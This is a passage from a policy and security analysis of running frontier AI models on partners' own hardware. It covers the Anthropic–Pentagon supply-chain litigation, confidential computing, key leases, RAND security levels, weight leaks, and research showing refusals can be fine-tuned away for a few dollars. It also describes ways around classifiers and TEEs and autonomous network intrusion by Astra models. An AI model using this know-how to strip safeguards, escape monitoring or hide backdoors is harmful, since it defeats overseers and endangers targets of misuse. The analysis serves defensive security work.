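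The terms give some grounds to doubt OpenAI's claim that it can "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, the first of which is mass domestic surveillance. Classifiers work best when the danger is visible in the text, as in a request for a nerve agent recipe. But an analyst could upload a large file of phone locations and ask which phones visited a certain address twice, and the request would read the same whether the phones belonged to foreign soldiers or to Americans. The wording added on March 2 prohibits "deliberate" tracking of Americans, and a classifier can't easily tell whether tracking is deliberate. A cleared engineer who knows the project could ask about the file, so the staff may matter more than the software for this red line.

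The clause on weapons has a similar gap. The contract lets the Department use the system "for all lawful purposes" and forbids using it to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Department policy requires human control. Where no rule requires human control, the clause doesn't forbid this use. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so a later change in policy won't loosen it. It also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on an edge device, which the agreement excludes. Excluding edge devices does make this use harder, because a weapon that depends on a distant data centre is vulnerable to jamming and delay. But a model in the cloud could still choose targets and send them to a weapon by radio.

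Nothing public shows how the agreement has worked in practice. The Department excluded its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, which are among the customers most likely to do surveillance. They would have to sign a new agreement to be included.

### Los Alamos and Google's isolated cloud

Other installations fall between these two arrangements. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would put one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, with Microsoft's help. The weights are therefore on a machine that the laboratory operates. Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, share Venado. For work on nuclear security, OpenAI said it would review proposed uses selectively and have researchers with security clearances advise on safety. This gives OpenAI some influence over which projects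 begin, but much less over what users type after that.

Google sells a more standardised product, Google Distributed Cloud, which is a package of hardware and software that runs Google's cloud services in a customer's own data centre. Customers have been able to run Gemini models on it since 2025. One version is air-gapped, with no connection to the internet or to Google, so Google can't watch requests as they arrive or suspend an account remotely. The weights are stored at the customer's site, and the customer or a contractor can run the system day to day. But Google designs the machines and the software that the model runs on, so it can decide in advance how hard the weights are to extract. Anthropic had no comparable influence over its partners' platforms.

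### When the supplier is the danger

A partner may see the control a developer keeps over the model as a greater danger than the control it loses, because the developer could restrict the model for bad reasons as well as good ones.

Michael made this case in a four-page memorandum of March 2, which became the government's main justification for excluding Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the Department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

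The government dropped the first of these concerns during the lawsuit. On March 17 Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later, in a second declaration, he left out that claim and wrote only about model updates. The government's final position was that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. An installed model also can't drift, because it doesn't change unless the Department accepts a replacement.

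The fear of a poisoned update is more reasonable. The Department tests new models by giving them prompts, which can miss a backdoor, as Qi and colleagues' experiment showed. The district court observed, however, that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic.

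Judge Lin did not accept distrust as a sufficient reason. Section 3252 of the military procurement code, the law she was applying, defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, which do not include a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and she pointed to conduct that didn't fit a real fear of sabotage. The day after the Department completed its designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. In April, according to press reports, the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's Mythos.

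The Department had also excluded Anthropic under a second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review exclusions under that law, and on September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the government in case No. 26-1049. The law's definition covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny or disrupt its function. Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that this requires no bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

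The D.C. Circuit majority wrote that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that keep it from performing certain tasks, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The refusal at the Centers for Disease Control, though, came from the commercial model, not Claude Gov. The court also cited the dispute over the foreign operation, which had left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

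Anthropic's lack of a kill switch made little difference to this reasoning. The company had argued in its opening brief in April that it has no access to Claude after deployment, as Miller and Swift (2026) reported for the legal news service MLex. At the hearing in May, Katsas was willing to set the kill switch aside and said the remaining concern was that the model is unpredictable, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training every new version, and that the Department can't use AI systems "trapped in amber". The Department could refuse an update, but its model would soon be outdated.

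A partner that runs the machines controls every request but still depends on the developer for the next model. That dependence leaves the developer some power, but it is a weak safeguard against misuse, because withholding a future model does not stop harm that somebody is doing with the present one.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage", and so covers only intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not mean the law to reach a contractor that openly and honestly enforces its own restrictions. She also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Because she found that the law didn't authorise the exclusion, she did not need to decide whether the exclusion violated the First Amendment, as Reason's *Anthropic’s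 “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) explains. The majority did decide that question, and concluded that the Department acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its advocacy.

The two courts agree more than their results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law, so one designation can be struck down without invalidating the other. But the courts disagree about why the Department acted.

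OpenAI's agreement makes it harder to use the majority's reasoning as a measure of technical risk. OpenAI can block requests and update its classifiers while the Department is using the model, which gives it more power over a live operation than Anthropic ever had with Claude Gov. OpenAI would therefore be the more worrying supplier if the main concern were the ability to deny a function. Yet the Department accepted OpenAI's classifiers, and OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" clause. The Department evidently cared more about who decides which uses are allowed than about who has the technical ability to interrupt them.

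Anthropic has been excluded under the 2018 law since March. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the exclusion, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority has given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to the rehearing, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

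If the ruling stands, it will do the most to weaken refusals trained into the weights, which are the protection that best survives on-premises deployment. A supplier to the US military can keep these refusals even if it gives up its logs and classifiers. But under the majority's reading, they can help make the supplier a security risk, however openly it describes them. A company that wants defence contracts then has a reason to train fewer refusals into the models it delivers, and such a model will refuse fewer requests from a rogue employee or a thief who gets hold of it.

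## Keeping control of a model on someone else's hardware

Anthropic had no technical means of monitoring Claude Gov or switching it off after delivery. A developer can build in some of that control beforehand through confidential computing, which relies on processors that keep part of their memory hidden from the machine's owner. A partner can then store the weights on its own server without being able to read them.

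*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, is the most detailed public design. It sets out design principles rather than a finished product, but it lists installation on a customer's premises as one of the uses.

### From encrypted file to running model

Suppose a security firm wants to run a restricted model in its own server room because its requests describe unpatched flaws in its clients' systems. The developer sends the firm encrypted weights. Nobody can use them without the key, so the firm can keep them on ordinary disks. A thief might still copy them, hoping that the key will leak or that somebody will break the encryption.

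The weights can't stay encrypted while the model runs, because the processor needs the actual numbers to calculate an answer. The firm's server therefore needs a trusted execution environment, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. Even the operating system can't read its memory, and the hardware disables the debugging tools that an administrator could otherwise use to follow the calculation. A program called a loader runs inside this area, decrypts the weights, passes requests to the model and returns the answers.

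The loader contains no secrets, so both sides can read its source code. The developer checks that it never sends out the weights, and the firm checks that it doesn't leak clients' data. Each side can then compile the code independently and compare the results to make sure the finished program matches the source.

The developer also needs evidence that the firm's server is running this loader and not an altered version that writes the weights to a disk, which remote attestation provides. At startup, the hardware computes a hash of the software, a short code that changes if the software changes, and signs the hash with a private key. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company fixes this key in the silicon of its Blackwell AI processors during manufacture, and no software can read it. A verification service compares the signed reports from the AI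 processor and the main processor with a list of known good values.

The loader now requests the key to the weights from the developer's key server. It creates a temporary public and private key pair and includes the public key in its signed report. The server checks the report, encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key, and sends it back. The reply travels over the firm's network, but only the loader has the private key needed to decrypt it. The loader then decrypts the weights, and the model starts.

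The key's security depends heavily on where the key server runs. A cloud company's own key service is the most convenient, but an intruder who took over the developer's administrator account there could change the rules and obtain the key. A server on the developer's own machine avoids this risk but is harder to build securely. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging each use of the key wherever the server runs. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the server offline except when somebody needs to start the model.

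### A key that expires

If the developer stops releasing the key, the firm can't restart the model, but any copy already in use keeps running. NVIDIA describes attestation as "typically a one-time startup event", and a server can run for months without restarting.

A developer could extend the design by requiring the key to be renewed. The loader would request a renewal at fixed intervals and erase the decrypted weights from memory if none arrived. The firm couldn't remove this function, because an altered loader would have a different hash and the server would not send it the key.

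The length of the lease determines how long a misuser can keep using the model after the developer decides to end access. With a 24-hour lease, the model stops within a day. But it also stops if the firm's internet connection fails for two days, perhaps during an attack on one of its clients. A 30-day lease would outlast that outage but give a misuser up to a month. The loader also needs a clock that the firm can't set back, or the lease might never run out.

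Some partners will refuse any lease, because a lease would let the developer disable the model during an operation. The Department of War wrongly feared that Anthropic had this power.

### Safeguards inside the protected area

The developer can put its classifiers in the protected area with the model, so that every request must pass through them. If a rogue employee at the firm asks for code to break into a hospital's network, the classifier can block the request as it would on the developer's own servers. The loader can also keep a log, encrypt it so that only the developer can read it, and store it on the firm's disks. The firm could delete the log, but if the loader numbers the entries, the developer will notice the gap and can refuse the next renewal.

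Updates also become easier to enforce. When the developer improves a classifier, it can set the key server to accept only the new version after a certain date. The firm then has to install the update to keep using the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that the server must stop accepting versions with known security flaws, because an attacker could run an old version and use the flaw to access the weights.

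The same hardware can also prevent the developer from monitoring use. The security firm wanted its own installation to protect its clients' secrets, and the design lets a customer verify that the loader doesn't save or log requests. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells a service called Model Vault Encrypted on this basis. Its *Security Model* states the goal that nobody involved in running the service, including Cohere, can read a customer's requests or the answers. Whether the hardware helps or hinders the developer in detecting misuse therefore depends on what the developer and customer agree to put in the loader. They could agree on something like OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which sends the developer only the category and severity of a problem.

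The table shows what each part of the design gives back to the developer, and what happens on a network with no outside connection, such as a classified one.

| Part | What the developer regains | On an isolated network |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights | No monitoring, restriction or revocation, but stored copies are useless to a thief | Works as before |
| Remote attestation | Proof that the approved software is running, which makes the restrictions enforceable | Needs a verifier on site, or a courier to carry the reports out |
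| Key release | Restriction of where the model can start, a record of each start, and revocation at the next restart | Needs a key server on site, or a courier to bring the key |
| Expiring lease | Revocation when the lease runs out | Needs a courier for each renewal |
| Classifiers in the protected area | Restriction of what users can do | Works, but updates arrive late |
| Logs in the protected area | Monitoring | The developer sees the logs only if the partner lets them out |

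A key server on the partner's site creates a new weakness. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if another party controls the server and only software protects it, that party can technically obtain the key. The developer could instead put the key service inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves it. But then the developer can't withhold the key, and has to rely on the lease expiring to end access. If the lease lasts 90 days and a cleared employee brings each renewal by hand, a partner that fell out with the developer could keep using the model for up to three months. That is still better for the developer than an installed copy that never stops working.

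### Cost and maturity

Confidential computing slows a model only slightly, according to tests by NVIDIA, which sells the hardware. NVIDIA ran Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 397 billion parameters, on its Blackwell Ultra processors with the protection on and off, using short and long inputs and between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. The protection reduced the number of tokens per second by between 1.0% and 7.5%, with the largest loss at 128 simultaneous short requests. NVIDIA's headline figure of 98% of normal performance is near the top of the measured range of 92.5% to 99%.

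Confidential computing has matured quickly. Experts interviewed by the research organisation RAND for *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) overwhelmingly agreed that it was the next step in protecting weights, but RAND judged that it was not ready for production use. In 2025 Pattern Labs and Anthropic could cite only exploratory work on NVIDIA's H100 processors. That work, Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), aimed to keep users' chats private. By 2026 companies were selling the technique.

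*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft by an industry task force, points out that Blackwell's memory isolation depends on a second trusted execution environment in the main processor. A flaw in either chip could therefore expose the weights. Current systems also don't prevent an attacker from combining several permitted operations to get data out. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, removes the dependence on the main processor by having the AI processor control its own memory. But new hardware takes years to develop, so Thiergart and colleagues urge AI companies to involve chip makers early.

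### When the partner owns the building

Researchers have published attacks that defeat trusted execution environments when the attacker has physical access to the machine. Manufacturers mostly don't promise to prevent such attacks. Thiergart and colleagues note that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, and RAND found in 2024 that the trusted execution environments in AI processors had no protection against them.

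The exclusion makes sense in a cloud company's data centre, where guards keep customers and strangers away from the machines. In the partner's own building, the guards work for the partner, which is who the hardware is supposed to keep out. The partner's engineers can work on the machine undisturbed for months and practise on identical ones. They need to succeed only once, because an expired lease has no effect on weights already copied. If they also extracted a chip's signing key, they could forge attestation reports, and the developer's server might keep renewing the lease of a machine that no longer protected anything.

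The hardware still limits who can steal the model. Without it, any administrator can copy the weights with a single command. The hardware forces an administrator, or an intruder working over the internet, to find a flaw in the protected area, and a rogue employee with a key to the server room needs specialist skills and equipment. This is a large improvement at an honest security firm, but it protects far less against an intelligence service or a partner that decides as an organisation to take the weights.

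A developer can make physical attacks harder by sealing the processors in a tamper-resistant enclosure, which RAND recommends for its highest security level. It could also require an independent company to house and guard the machines, but the partner would then lose some of the benefit it wanted from having the model on site.

### Other ways to keep hold of the weights

A developer could keep control of a model by splitting it between its own hardware and the partner's. A neural network processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes numbers to the next. The partner could run some of the layers and the developer the rest, so that neither site could produce an answer alone. The developer could end access immediately by no longer responding. But the two sites have to exchange numbers for every token the model writes. If a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, a simple version can write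 at most 20 tokens a second in one conversation, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes at least 50 seconds. A split model also can't work on an isolated network.

The partner's share of the model also carries risk. RAND warns that a thief might gain dangerous capabilities from as little as a quarter of some models' weights. The partner also sees the inputs and outputs of the missing layers and could use them to train a replacement, much as in distillation. Casper and colleagues treat partial access as an open technical problem and are mainly interested in it as a trial before a developer publishes the weights.

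The developer can lock the weights to particular hardware by encrypting them with a key that exists only inside one processor, so that a copy of the file won't run on any other machine. This suits isolated networks because it doesn't require an outside connection. But the lock alone doesn't monitor requests, and the partner can use the model for as long as the processor works. If the processor fails, the developer has to encrypt the weights again for its replacement. Physical attacks that defeat the trusted execution environment holding the key also defeat the lock.

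**Computing on encrypted data.** Homomorphic encryption allows a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. In one well-known scheme, the computer adds 3 and 4 by multiplying their encrypted forms, which gives the encrypted form of 7. If a whole model could run this way, the readable weights would never be on the partner's site, so taking the machine apart would not expose them. The answers would also be encrypted, and the partner would need the developer's key to read them, so the developer could refuse at any time. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the method is not yet mature enough for the scale and speed that AI models require.

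A developer can fingerprint a model by giving each partner a slightly different copy. If one turns up on the internet, the differences show which partner it came from. The simplest method is to alter the last digits of some weights, but a thief would probably erase this mark by rounding the weights to make the model smaller. RAND notes that models still perform decently when rounded to 4 bits per weight. A sturdier method is to make each partner's copy give its own odd answer to a secret question. The developer can ask the question even if the thief only offers the model through a website, although further training might remove the answer.

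A fingerprint deters partners that have a reputation or a contract to lose, and it shows the developer whose site to investigate after a leak. It can't stop the leak or recall the copy. It also doesn't identify the thief, so an honest partner that was hacked would look the same as one that sold the weights. Casper and colleagues also list methods for tracing models as an unsolved problem.

### RAND's security levels applied to a partner's site

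RAND's report defines five security levels by the attackers a system can probably withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. RAND wrote the levels for AI developers, but it lists on-premises deployment as one of the five environments where a model needs protection.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | What it would ask of a partner's site |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encryption where practical, logs of who opens the weights, two-step logins |
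| SL2 | Most professional criminals looking for easy targets | Weights only on servers in guarded rooms, hardware security keys, a security test by outsiders |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Machines used for nothing else, software that prevents even authorised staff from copying the weights, at most 20 people able to make copies |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Confidential computing that withstands physical attack, a hardware limit on outgoing data, no phones near the machines, about 100 security staff |
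| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network or specially built tamper-resistant machines, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

For many partners, the largest step is from SL2 to SL3. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, such as a rogue employee. SL3 calls for a security team of at least 24 people or 5% of the organisation's staff, whichever is larger. A security firm with 60 employees might have the expertise but would need 24 of them to guard the model.

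The SL4 limit on outgoing data relies on a model's weights being much larger than its answers. RAND suggests, as an example, that no more than 5% of the size of the weights should leave the protected site in a year. For a one-terabyte model, that is 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1,600 bytes a second. At roughly four bytes per token, the whole site could send out about 400 tokens a second, enough for perhaps ten conversations at once. A thief held to the same limit would need 20 years to copy the full file, or five years if the weights took up 16 bits each and the thief rounded them to 4. Some experts told RAND that such limits were extremely useful, and others that they didn't work and would severely hamper legitimate use.

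Read literally, RAND's rules exclude partners at the higher levels. At SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights. A trusted execution environment might satisfy that rule, since the partner has the machine but can't read the weights inside. At SL4, third parties also may not have access to the protected equipment, and a partner that runs the machines has that access. A developer that commits to SL4 for a model would therefore have to host the model itself or staff the partner's site with its own people.

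Developers don't reach the higher levels on their own sites either. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, SL5 task force co-leader Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, and that some were much further behind. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays a Financial Times report of December 4, 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) summarises the same report as placing them below level 3. The ratings come from unnamed sources, but they fit Thiergart's estimate and suggest slow progress over 18 months.

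If a capable state can already steal the weights from the developer, giving a partner a copy adds less risk from that state than it would if the developer were secure. The copy still gives the state a second target, which may be easier to steal from. The added risk is clearer with criminals and insiders, whom a developer near SL3 can mostly stop. A partner at SL2 would expose the weights to them, so the partner's site should be at least as secure as the developer's.

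Few security firms could meet that standard, but a defence ministry might exceed it. The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues calls for an isolated network in rooms built to US rules for classified intelligence, and a ministry may already have both. It could then guard the weights against other states better than the developer can. But it would also have the laboratories and time to get past the developer's protections on the hardware.

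## Weight transfer: what is lost when the partner holds the model

Suppose the security firm receives the model as a file that it can read, copy and retrain without defeating any special hardware or asking the developer for a key. From then on, the developer depends on the firm to protect the model and to report any misuse.

### What happens to each safeguard

The system-level safeguards stay behind with the developer. The model-level ones come with the file, but the partner can change them.

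| Safeguard | On the developer's servers | After a weight transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Login and identity checks | Keep out strangers and closed accounts | Exist only if the partner sets up its own |
| Stricter limits for suspicious accounts | The developer sets them for each account | Gone, unless the partner builds its own |
| Classifiers | Block harmful requests and answers | Run only if the partner installs them |
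| Logs and human review | Reveal patterns across many requests | The partner can keep logs, but the developer sees only what the partner sends |
| Fixes for new jailbreaks | Protect every user at once | Work only if the partner installs them |
| Suspension | Ends an account's use of the model | Has nothing to act on |
| Trained refusals | Decline many harmful requests | Come with the weights, but retraining removes them |
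| Knowledge left out of the training data | Limits what the model can explain | Stays missing until somebody teaches it to the model or supplies it in a prompt |

The safeguards OpenAI describes for its Astra model depend heavily on its servers. If OpenAI considers an account higher-risk, the model refuses a broader range of cyber requests, and the monitoring of high-risk users takes in more context. A copy on a private machine has no OpenAI account to assess, so it would lose these safeguards. It would keep its trained refusals at first. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so an unmodified copy would resist casual misuse fairly well.

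An honest firm can rebuild much of the outer protection by requiring logins, logging what its staff do and running classifiers that the developer supplies. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.ai, notes that anyone with the weights can easily disable these protections, but that they still prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated users. If the developer supplies classifiers, however, a rogue employee can copy them along with the model and practise getting past them at home without setting off an alert. What the employee learns may then work against the developer's hosted service, if that service uses similar classifiers.

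### Removing the refusals

Removing refusals from a model one holds has been cheap for years. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained Meta's Llama 2, the most capable open-weight model at its release. They generated harmful requests with compliant answers and used them to train a small add-on to the model, on one processor and for less than $200. The original model had refused 744 of 783 harmful test requests, and the retrained one refused 5. Its score on a broad knowledge test went from 62% to 63%, so the retraining had not made it less capable.

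By the following year, the cost had fallen to almost nothing. *Badllama 3* (2024) describes removing the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. An attacker can then share the result as an add-on of under 100 megabytes, which anyone with a copy of the model can attach without knowing how to remove the safety training themselves.

These experiments removed refusals but didn't try to make the models more dangerous. OpenAI tried to do both with its own gpt-oss models before publishing the weights in August 2025. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who had technical skill and at least a million dollars for computing but couldn't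 train a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles from security competitions.

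The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. But the retrained model beat o3, a stronger closed model, on only one biology benchmark in OpenAI's tests, and by one point. It did about as well as o3 in tests by the non-profit SecureBio. The cyber scores hardly changed. The original model had never refused those tasks, and the retrained one still failed for general reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early. In simulated networks, every model OpenAI tested scored 0% without hints.

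The cyber results suggest that someone who takes a model's weights gets mainly the abilities the developer trained into it. If so, the harm a stolen copy can do depends more on the model's strength than on the thief's skill at retraining. But Wallace and colleagues point out that they had little data and used simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the dangerous documents OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. OpenAI also wanted to release the model and cited these results as one reason for doing so.

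### Safeguards that resist retraining

Researchers have been trying to build safeguards that survive such changes, a property called tamper resistance. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including five with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. For each attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a knowledge test by no more than 10%. Without that limit, they might have counted models that agreed to everything but had become too incompetent to help anyone. They scored answers from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly the model complied.

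Every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. One defence, which trains the model against simulated attacks, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack. Most of the models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, but larger size didn't seem to help. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 0.93 after training on 64 harmful examples.

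Some defences did work against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and only 2% harmful data. One defence cut a model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences could be useful on a hosted fine-tuning service, where an attacker has to hide harmful examples among ordinary ones. Someone with the weights doesn't need to hide anything and can train for as long as they like.

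Claims about tamper resistance need outside testing. Inventors often report that their defences withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best lasted only several hundred when other researchers attacked them. Methods for making a model unlearn dangerous knowledge have done no better. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods, because the methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

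Keeping dangerous knowledge out from the start has worked better. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents about the biology relevant to weapons. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in one version a small classifier then identified the harmless ones to keep. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and the filtered models did about as well as the others on unrelated subjects.

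The researchers then attacked the filtered models by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. The models showed substantial resistance throughout. Training on ordinary text, which quickly undid a rival defence, didn't restore the knowledge.

Ten thousand steps is still not much of an obstacle. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, which would cost about $136, assuming each rents for $4 an hour. Good training data may cost more. The biology dataset used in the attack and its accompanying tests cost over $200,000 to create, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and expert help to assemble something similar. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of a bottleneck the data is.

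Even without further training, a filtered model could answer questions about the missing biology if the prompt contained the relevant text. A second defence, which scrambles the model's processing of dangerous topics, prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. However, a thief who can find the right text may not gain much from the model. Filtering also has to be thorough. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biology data used to train gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores.

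The security firm doesn't need knowledge of pathogens, so the developer could filter it out of any model it transfers. Filtering would be nearly useless against cyber misuse, because the firm wants the model for its ability to find flaws in software, and a criminal would want it for the same reason. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers of closed models could keep dual-use knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. A developer could give the partner a filtered model and keep the database on its own servers, where it could still log access and cut it off. But skills such as writing exploits are harder to separate from the model than facts are.

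### Two models that escaped from chosen recipients

Meta announced its language model LLaMA on February 24, 2023. The largest version had 65 billion parameters. Meta didn't publish the weights, but researchers at universities, governments, civil society organisations and industry laboratories could apply for them, and Meta decided case by case. The licence allowed only non-commercial research.

On March 3, a week after the announcement, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which everyone who downloads a file also helps distribute it, so Meta had no single server to shut down. Meta didn't publicly name the recipient who had leaked the file.

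Meta continued to give the model to approved researchers and sent takedown notices to websites that hosted the weights or tools for downloading them. The notices made the files slightly harder to find but didn't affect copies people already had. Within two weeks of the leak, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. In June two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking how the company had assessed the risks. In July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially.

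The second case involves a customer that fits the definition of a partner even more closely. In January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a 70-billion-parameter model called Miqu to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Users noticed that it answered much like a closed model from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed the connection on January 31, writing that "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2.

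According to Mensch, the leaked copy was compressed and carried a watermark. Watermarking is a form of fingerprinting that can link a leak to a partner, but Mistral has not said whether the watermark led it to the customer. Despite the compression, users improved the model by converting the weights back into a standard format and building new versions from them. Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the uploader might consider crediting Mistral, but he didn't demand that Hugging Face remove the files.

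Neither leak is known to have led to a serious attack, probably because the models weren't capable of much harm. LLaMA had no trained refusals to remove, and Mistral described Miqu as an old model. These cases can't be used to estimate how often partners leak weights, because developers rarely publish how many organisations have them. They do show that weights can leak easily, since neither leak is known to have involved a break-in and the Miqu leak came from an enthusiastic employee. That risk is hard to detect by vetting the employer.

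### What an unguarded frontier model can do

Today's strongest models could do much more damage. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes tests of the models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute designed the network with likely attackers in mind, had the security design reviewed and deliberately left no way in. The models had to find and exploit a route by themselves.

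GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts without human help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing power. The institute's blog post gives a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). OpenAI's cyber tests of gpt-oss sixteen months earlier used different networks, so the scores aren't comparable. Still, the finding that a retrained copy of gpt-oss could barely attack a network is weak evidence about what a stolen copy of Astra could do.

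The institute warns that the results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use. That makes them more relevant to a weight transfer, and probably closer to how a stolen copy would perform, because a thief with the weights faces no system-level safeguards and can train the refusals away.

The result is also less alarming because a setup error gave the models a head start and no security team was watching the network. Real defenders might notice an intruder during a five-hour attack. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, offers some evidence for this. In Irregular's individual challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both attacking simulated networks and finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion, about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems,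 though the model had not managed to attack fully hardened targets.

Many real networks are weaker than Zero Energy, and some are unmonitored at night. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber. A model reaches that threshold if, for example, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a general goal.

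A thief with a private copy has no account to lose and can repeat a failed attack as often as the hardware allows.

### The hardware a thief needs

The thief needs enough processor memory to hold the weights. The amount follows from the number of parameters and the number of bits used to store each one:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

For a 70-billion-parameter model, this gives 70 gigabytes at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits, in line with Lermen and colleagues' figures. The table applies the formula to larger models and shows how many Nvidia H100 processors, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, are needed for the weights alone. The last two rows are hypothetical because the leading developers don't publish their models' sizes.

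| Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | H100 processors at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
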